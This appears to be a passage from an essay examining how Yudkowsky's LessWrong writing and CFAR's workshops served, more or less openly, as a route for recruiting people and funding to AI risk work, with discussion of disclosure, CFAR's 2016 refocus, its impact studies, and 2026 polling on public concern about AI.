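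The essays conflict less than they seem to, because the billionaire's separate budgets are a deliberate use of mental accounting. Yudkowsky tells the billionaire to enter the X-Prize under "impressing friends", where it competes with a speedboat and takes nothing from charity. Within the budget for doing good, however, every charity competes with every other, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning AI risk belongs in that budget. A donor can therefore fund a glamorous project without taking money from one that offers only expected results, but projects that offer only expected results compete with each other.

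One reader, a student named Kaj Sotala, acted on the advice at once. Sotala had been splitting $30 a month equally among three charities, despite hearing what seemed to Sotala strong arguments for choosing one. *It's Okay to Be at Least a Little Irrational* describes how Sotala read that it was fine to give some money just for the good feeling, and no longer needed to defend the habit. Sotala then cancelled two of the donations and tripled the third, which went to an unnamed institute that was almost certainly Yudkowsky's. The total stayed at $30, so the other two charities lost exactly what the institute gained. But the story also supports Yudkowsky's view of how people respond to pressure, since Sotala switched to a single charity only after reading that inefficient giving was acceptable.

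### A separate place for the argument

Yudkowsky hoped that once the ranking of causes had its own forum, the neediest projects would attract more investment, which would lower the return on each further dollar until no cause was clearly the best. But this only happens if donors know the ranking and follow it. The donors who could do the most additional good by switching causes may never visit the forum. The forum could still matter a great deal if its few visitors were very rich.

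A reader of *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* who had worked in fundraising suggested a gentler way to compare charities. If a donor cares about education in New York, a fundraiser could describe a programme that gives the same benefit to ten times as many people elsewhere, and propose splitting the gift. This ranks charities by an aim the donor already has, without telling them that their past giving was a waste, and makes use of the wish to spread donations around. It would probably move some money to better education programmes, but it gives a fundraiser no way to move a donor's support from schools to AI risk.

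The limit Yudkowsky set with his salsa-dancing example also requires some ranking of causes. He asked advocates to tolerate any project they would want done on behalf of humanity, so they have to judge whether a project is good enough, though not which is best. That is much easier for salsa lessons than for a borderline project. In a later LessWrong discussion, a critic argued that promoting cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them) did so little good for its cost that it shouldn't be considered as a way of helping the world. Another reader replied by quoting Yudkowsky's passage on altruistic akrasics. The critic accepted the general point and admitted that the judgement about cryonics might be wrong, but did not withdraw it. Deciding whether cryonics deserved tolerance meant comparing it with other causes, in the kind of open discussion that Yudkowsky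 had wanted to keep free of such comparisons.

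## How the argument was used to bring people to AI risk

When Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, he restricted discussion of his own cause more strictly than discussion of anyone else's. Until the end of April 2009, he barred the topics of artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do most of what a human mind can) and the singularity (the runaway progress that might follow once such machines improve themselves). Readers joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and called his employer "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

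The ban gave the site a couple of months to attract people who cared about reasoning and had no interest in AI. Yudkowsky's older essays often discussed AI and were public, so the ban didn't conceal what he believed.

### The ulterior motive

On 27 April, three days before the ban ended, Yudkowsky finished his two years of near-daily writing with the essay "The End (of Sequences)". He planned to withdraw gradually because he thought others could replace him more easily as a teacher of rationality than in his work on AI. He then confessed, "once again", to ulterior motives.

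Yudkowsky hoped that readers who did not care about AI risk would help some other group, such as GiveWell or the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing, and mention that LessWrong had sent them. The group might then speak well of rationality, and somebody there would read more and eventually give money or skilled work to the Singularity Institute.

As an invented example, suppose LessWrong has 1,000 readers and 2% of them, or 20 people, end up helping the institute. Another 100 readers join other groups, and each sends back two new readers. If 2% of those 200 also help the institute, this route adds 4 people. The institute would gain more if inclusiveness kept readers from leaving. A site that pushed AI risk at everyone might have had only 500 readers, and at the same 2% that would mean 10 helpers instead of 20.

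Yudkowsky asked himself whether his inclusiveness was a pretence, and whether he had gambled only on the activism that would flow to his own cause. He answered, "Yes, of course I did," because his expected value calculation favoured it. But he added that he had "faithfully served the integrity of that pretense", since his cause needed it too. He also wrote that he had served rationality for its own sake, and would not insist on recruiting every rationalist he created.

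A reader could take some comfort from this, because someone who faithfully keeps up a pretence treats other causes much as a sincere person would. But the promise depends on a calculation that inclusiveness helps work on AI risk. If it stopped helping, a person who reasoned this way would have much less reason to remain inclusive.

The direct approach worked immediately. One reader who had meant only to say thank you gave the institute $30 instead. Another asked about volunteering near Chicago, and someone considering taking on summer interns in the Bay Area invited others hoping to volunteer to send an email.

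You can't tell whether teaching is slanted from whether the teacher discloses an ulterior motive. Suppose a bank runs free classes on household budgets because it hopes the students will open accounts. Students can allow for this motive when they decide how far to trust the teacher only if the bank discloses it. But the bank could disclose its motive and still slant the teaching, for example by claiming that a savings account is always the best use of spare money. It could also hide its motive and teach budgeting fairly.

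Yudkowsky disclosed his motive, though a newcomer could have read LessWrong for weeks without noticing it. It is harder to judge whether he slanted his teaching. He chose to explain scope insensitivity and expected utility partly because the case for AI risk depends on them. Understanding both also helps someone choose between two malaria charities, and he did not tell readers that they had to worry about AI once they had learned these ideas.

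### Cause neutrality at CFAR

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) tested the arrangement for much longer. It split off from the Singularity Institute in 2012 to run workshops that lasted four days or more and cost $3,900. Two of its founders, Julia Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith, joined expecting *cause neutrality*, meaning that CFAR would teach reasoning without favouring any cause. Another founder, Anna Salamon, had worked on AI risk since 2008. She estimates that about twenty people worked on it then, doing the equivalent of perhaps five full-time jobs.

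In December 2016 Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would concentrate on improving the thinking of people who worked on existential risk, especially from AI. She thought this work suffered more from poor collective reasoning than from a shortage of people who endorsed it. Her slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts and is lower for better ones. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens, and one who gives it 50% scores 0.25. One reader objected that boosting Brier scores would therefore mean making forecasts worse.

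Nine days later she explained what neutrality CFAR would keep. Instructors would give students all the information the students would want, even if the staff thought some of it misleading, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any view. CFAR should also do nothing "that would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". The last rule is a good test for a hidden motive. A class on probability passes, because it works just as well if students know that the teacher hopes some of them will go into AI safety. An interview would fail the test if the interviewers claimed to be looking for curiosity but were really looking for future AI researchers.

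Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up", most notably with Galef and Smith. She compared her mistake to promising a friend to finish a project by Tuesday and then not finishing it, and said it came more from poor planning than from deviousness.

Her later accounts suggest that the motive affected her work at CFAR as well as what she told two colleagues. In a comment on LessWrong, she recalled that the first camps in 2012 included a class or two on AI safety, which CFAR then dropped from the official programme. She still cared about AI safety, and this influenced her efforts to keep control of the organisation and her choice of whom to admit. It also made her want to teach Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI. She wrote that CFAR's openness about all this varied from year to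 year.

In *What’s going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon adds that she had been frightened about AI all the time. She thought the participants most worth her attention were those who might do good AI safety work, donate, or spread the group's culture, and she was too tired to take much interest in people with other skills.

Teaching Bayes' theorem is not slanted in itself, since it is just as useful to a doctor interpreting a test for a rare disease. The choice of students seems a greater danger. Teachers who keep inviting back people who already think like them will refine their methods on those people, and may never learn what would have helped or persuaded anyone else.

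Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR curriculum director, makes a harsher charge in the discussion under Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). He writes that certain staff members had agendas, often unstated, that could come before the interests of participants, but adds that this did not seem to be a problem for at least 95% of them. He gives few details, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

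### Who paid for the workshops

Salamon reports that a large majority of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from AI risk donors, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help their cause in some other way. Much of the workshop revenue came from effective altruists. AI risk was therefore like a cause that gains enough from teaching rationality to pay for it alone. This funding kept the workshops open to everyone, but it gave CFAR a strong reason to care how many students went on to work on AI.

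In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recommended a grant to CFAR of $1,035,000 over two years, including $120,000 for a summer programme in Europe for mathematically gifted teenagers. It wrote that its main interest in the workshops was that they drew people into the effective altruism community, and that it valued CFAR as a "pipeline" of talent, particularly for work on AI risk. It made the grant although it judged CFAR's management and operations to be below its usual standard, and $720,000 of it was for improving the organisation.

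The funder also gave an example of how the value of recruiting people depends on the work they are recruited for. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that finding researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons, it had finished evaluating MIRI and had substantially lowered that estimate, so each recruit seemed to be worth less even though CFAR had recruited no fewer people.

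### Objections to the new focus

Several supporters objected when CFAR announced its change of focus in 2016. One was a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended an early camp in 2011. The lawyer argued that if the staff spent nearly all their time with people who cared about AI risk, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that made AI risk look most important. Such errors would also be hard to notice, because nobody can measure whether AI risk has gone down the way someone working on global warming can check the temperature.

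The lawyer had hoped that rationality would produce tycoons, mayors and Olympic athletes, whose success would attract more people to it. Five years later, the lawyer saw some happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes whose success nobody could measure.

CFAR also lost money and students because of the change. The lawyer planned to stop making modest annual donations, and another reader, who had given less because of doubts about CFAR's neutrality, now refused to give anything. A participant in that year's May workshop had been willing to come partly because CFAR was, or seemed, separate from MIRI. This person was sceptical about AI risk and worried about what friends would think.

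CFAR's defenders replied that hiding the staff's priorities would have been worse, and some readers who disliked the new focus thanked Salamon for being honest about it. She also argued that CFAR was too small to serve every use of rationality equally well. One supporter thought that colleagues who know they share a goal can plan together with more confidence. Others argued that if you think AI may kill everyone within decades, spending half your week on general self-improvement classes looks hard to justify.

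The lawyer suggested that CFAR divide the seminars equally between AI researchers and the general public rather than abandon AI. Focus and urgency would justify giving AI researchers a larger share only if the public seminars contributed little to the work on AI. The lawyer's argument implies that they contributed a good deal, because students with other interests would expose mistakes that AI researchers shared. Being honest about the motive isn't enough either, because disclosure lets students allow for a slant but doesn't help the teachers find out whether they have one.

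### Whether the workshops changed how people think

CFAR tried to measure its results in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, in which its research associate Dan Keys compared surveys that 135 people completed shortly before a workshop and about a year later. Their satisfaction with their work had risen by 0.36 standard deviations and their conscientiousness by 0.24. They also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before the workshop.

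The results on reasoning were much weaker. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Of those who saw the puzzle before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those who saw it afterwards. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. On three other biases, the tests did not detect the bias even before the workshop, so they could not have shown an improvement.

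Keys's study had no control group, and people in their twenties often become more settled in a year anyway. It also left out two of CFAR's aims, the accuracy of people's beliefs and their effect on the world. Accuracy matters most for Yudkowsky's proposal, because a happier and better organised graduate may be a more useful volunteer but no readier to see the case for an unpopular cause. CFAR's later report on its impact in 2017 would not have shown whether graduates' beliefs became more accurate, since it covered only the organisation's contribution to effective altruism, as Dan from CFAR explained on LessWrong.

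### How many people the route brought in

CFAR's best-known success is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *What’s going on at CFAR?*, Salamon lists co-founding FLI among the things people did after attending workshops. Open Philanthropy examined the claim and concluded, from conversations with CFAR and comments by FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark, that the workshops had played a significant role. A supporter of CFAR wrote in 2016 that Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had attended workshops before helping to start FLI. They and other CFAR alumni helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety.

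The claim that CFAR alumni helped start FLI is fairly well supported, but it doesn't follow that a CFAR class changed their minds about AI. The workshops could have mattered just as much by introducing people already worried about AI to each other and to willing volunteers.

Selection also makes the rest of CFAR's record hard to interpret. If 25 of 100 attendees later work on AI risk, but 20 had already planned to, the workshop persuaded at most 5. About 1,900 people have attended a CFAR programme of four and a half days or longer, and Salamon favoured those with the skills and habits of thought that MIRI wanted. Many of them might have come to work on AI risk without a workshop.

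CFAR could have separated selection from persuasion by admitting a random half of its qualified applicants and comparing the careers of the two halves. It ran a small trial of this kind in 2012, which found gains in emotional stability and confidence. It did not repeat the trial for its 2015 study because it would have had to turn eager applicants away for a year. A survey of people who now work on AI safety could show how many came through LessWrong or CFAR, but it would miss everyone the workshops put off, and respondents can only guess what they would otherwise have done.

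An organiser of one three-week programme called it a resounding success because it had caused at least one very talented person to become an AI alignment researcher (someone who works on giving AI the right goals). Turning half of those present into researchers was never a realistic hope. One such recruit may justify three weeks' work if that person makes an important discovery, but this has little to do with raising the general level of rationality, or "sanity waterline".

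Some people also needed no training to see the argument. One reader told Salamon that a short story about postage stamps had been enough, years before he or she had heard of Bayesian reasoning, and suggested looking for people who already take strange ideas seriously instead of trying to create them. Those whom the workshops brought to AI risk may have been drawn by the company as much as by the arguments. Salamon says that many guests told her they had made their first friends since college at the workshops, and that some moved to the Bay Area to work at MIRI.

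Newcomers can now come to AI safety by other routes. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. AI safety has also become popular in computer science departments, where students can take it up without first reading about rationality.

### Addressing the public directly

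CFAR has since stopped recruiting for AI safety. In November 2025 it held a workshop that it describes, in *November 2025 workshop pilot program*, as its first mainline one since 2022. Davis_Kingsley and pregreene (2026), in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, announced another for 30 September to 4 October 2026. CFAR now calls itself "A" Center for Applied Rationality to avoid implying that it is the only one, and its instructors all work part-time.

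Salamon no longer asks people to pay or make sacrifices on the grounds that the workshops will somehow help with AI risk. She admits that CFAR hasn't shown it can support itself without that appeal, and says she would rather close it than go back to making the appeal. If CFAR does survive, that will be better evidence that people will pay for general rationality training than anything it did before 2020.

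MIRI now argues its case openly. In January 2024 it announced that it had turned towards policy and public communication, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about the consequences of building superhuman AI with current methods. In *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, the institute tells donors to expect a variety of experiments aimed at countering this danger, many of which will fail.

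In 2009 few people would listen to a direct appeal about AI risk, so it was sensible to teach them to reason first. AI has since become a familiar product and a regular news story. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

This counts against the claim that seeing the danger takes unusual rationality, at least today. Three quarters of Americans have not been taught to reason better since 2009. As with marijuana, familiarity probably did much more to change their views. Yudkowsky's claim may still have been true when he made it, because worrying about AI in 2009 meant taking seriously a machine that did not exist. The few people who did so could start work years before most of the public took an interest.

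But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and only 38% of those polled were very concerned. Someone can say yes because of a film or a news report about a rogue program, without knowing why a capable machine might pursue the wrong goal. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, the danger Yudkowsky writes about. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

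Worrying about AI is also not the same as supporting what MIRI wants. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. People can hold any of these views without giving time or money to the cause. Yudkowsky's old explanation for this, that people can't feel the size of the stakes, may still hold.

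The new attention has also brought a political divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% for liberals but was almost unchanged for conservatives, at 44%. If the gap keeps growing, AI risk could become a marker of political loyalty, as gun control was in the experiment by Kahan and his colleagues. Teaching more people to reason would then help the cause less than it could have in 2009.
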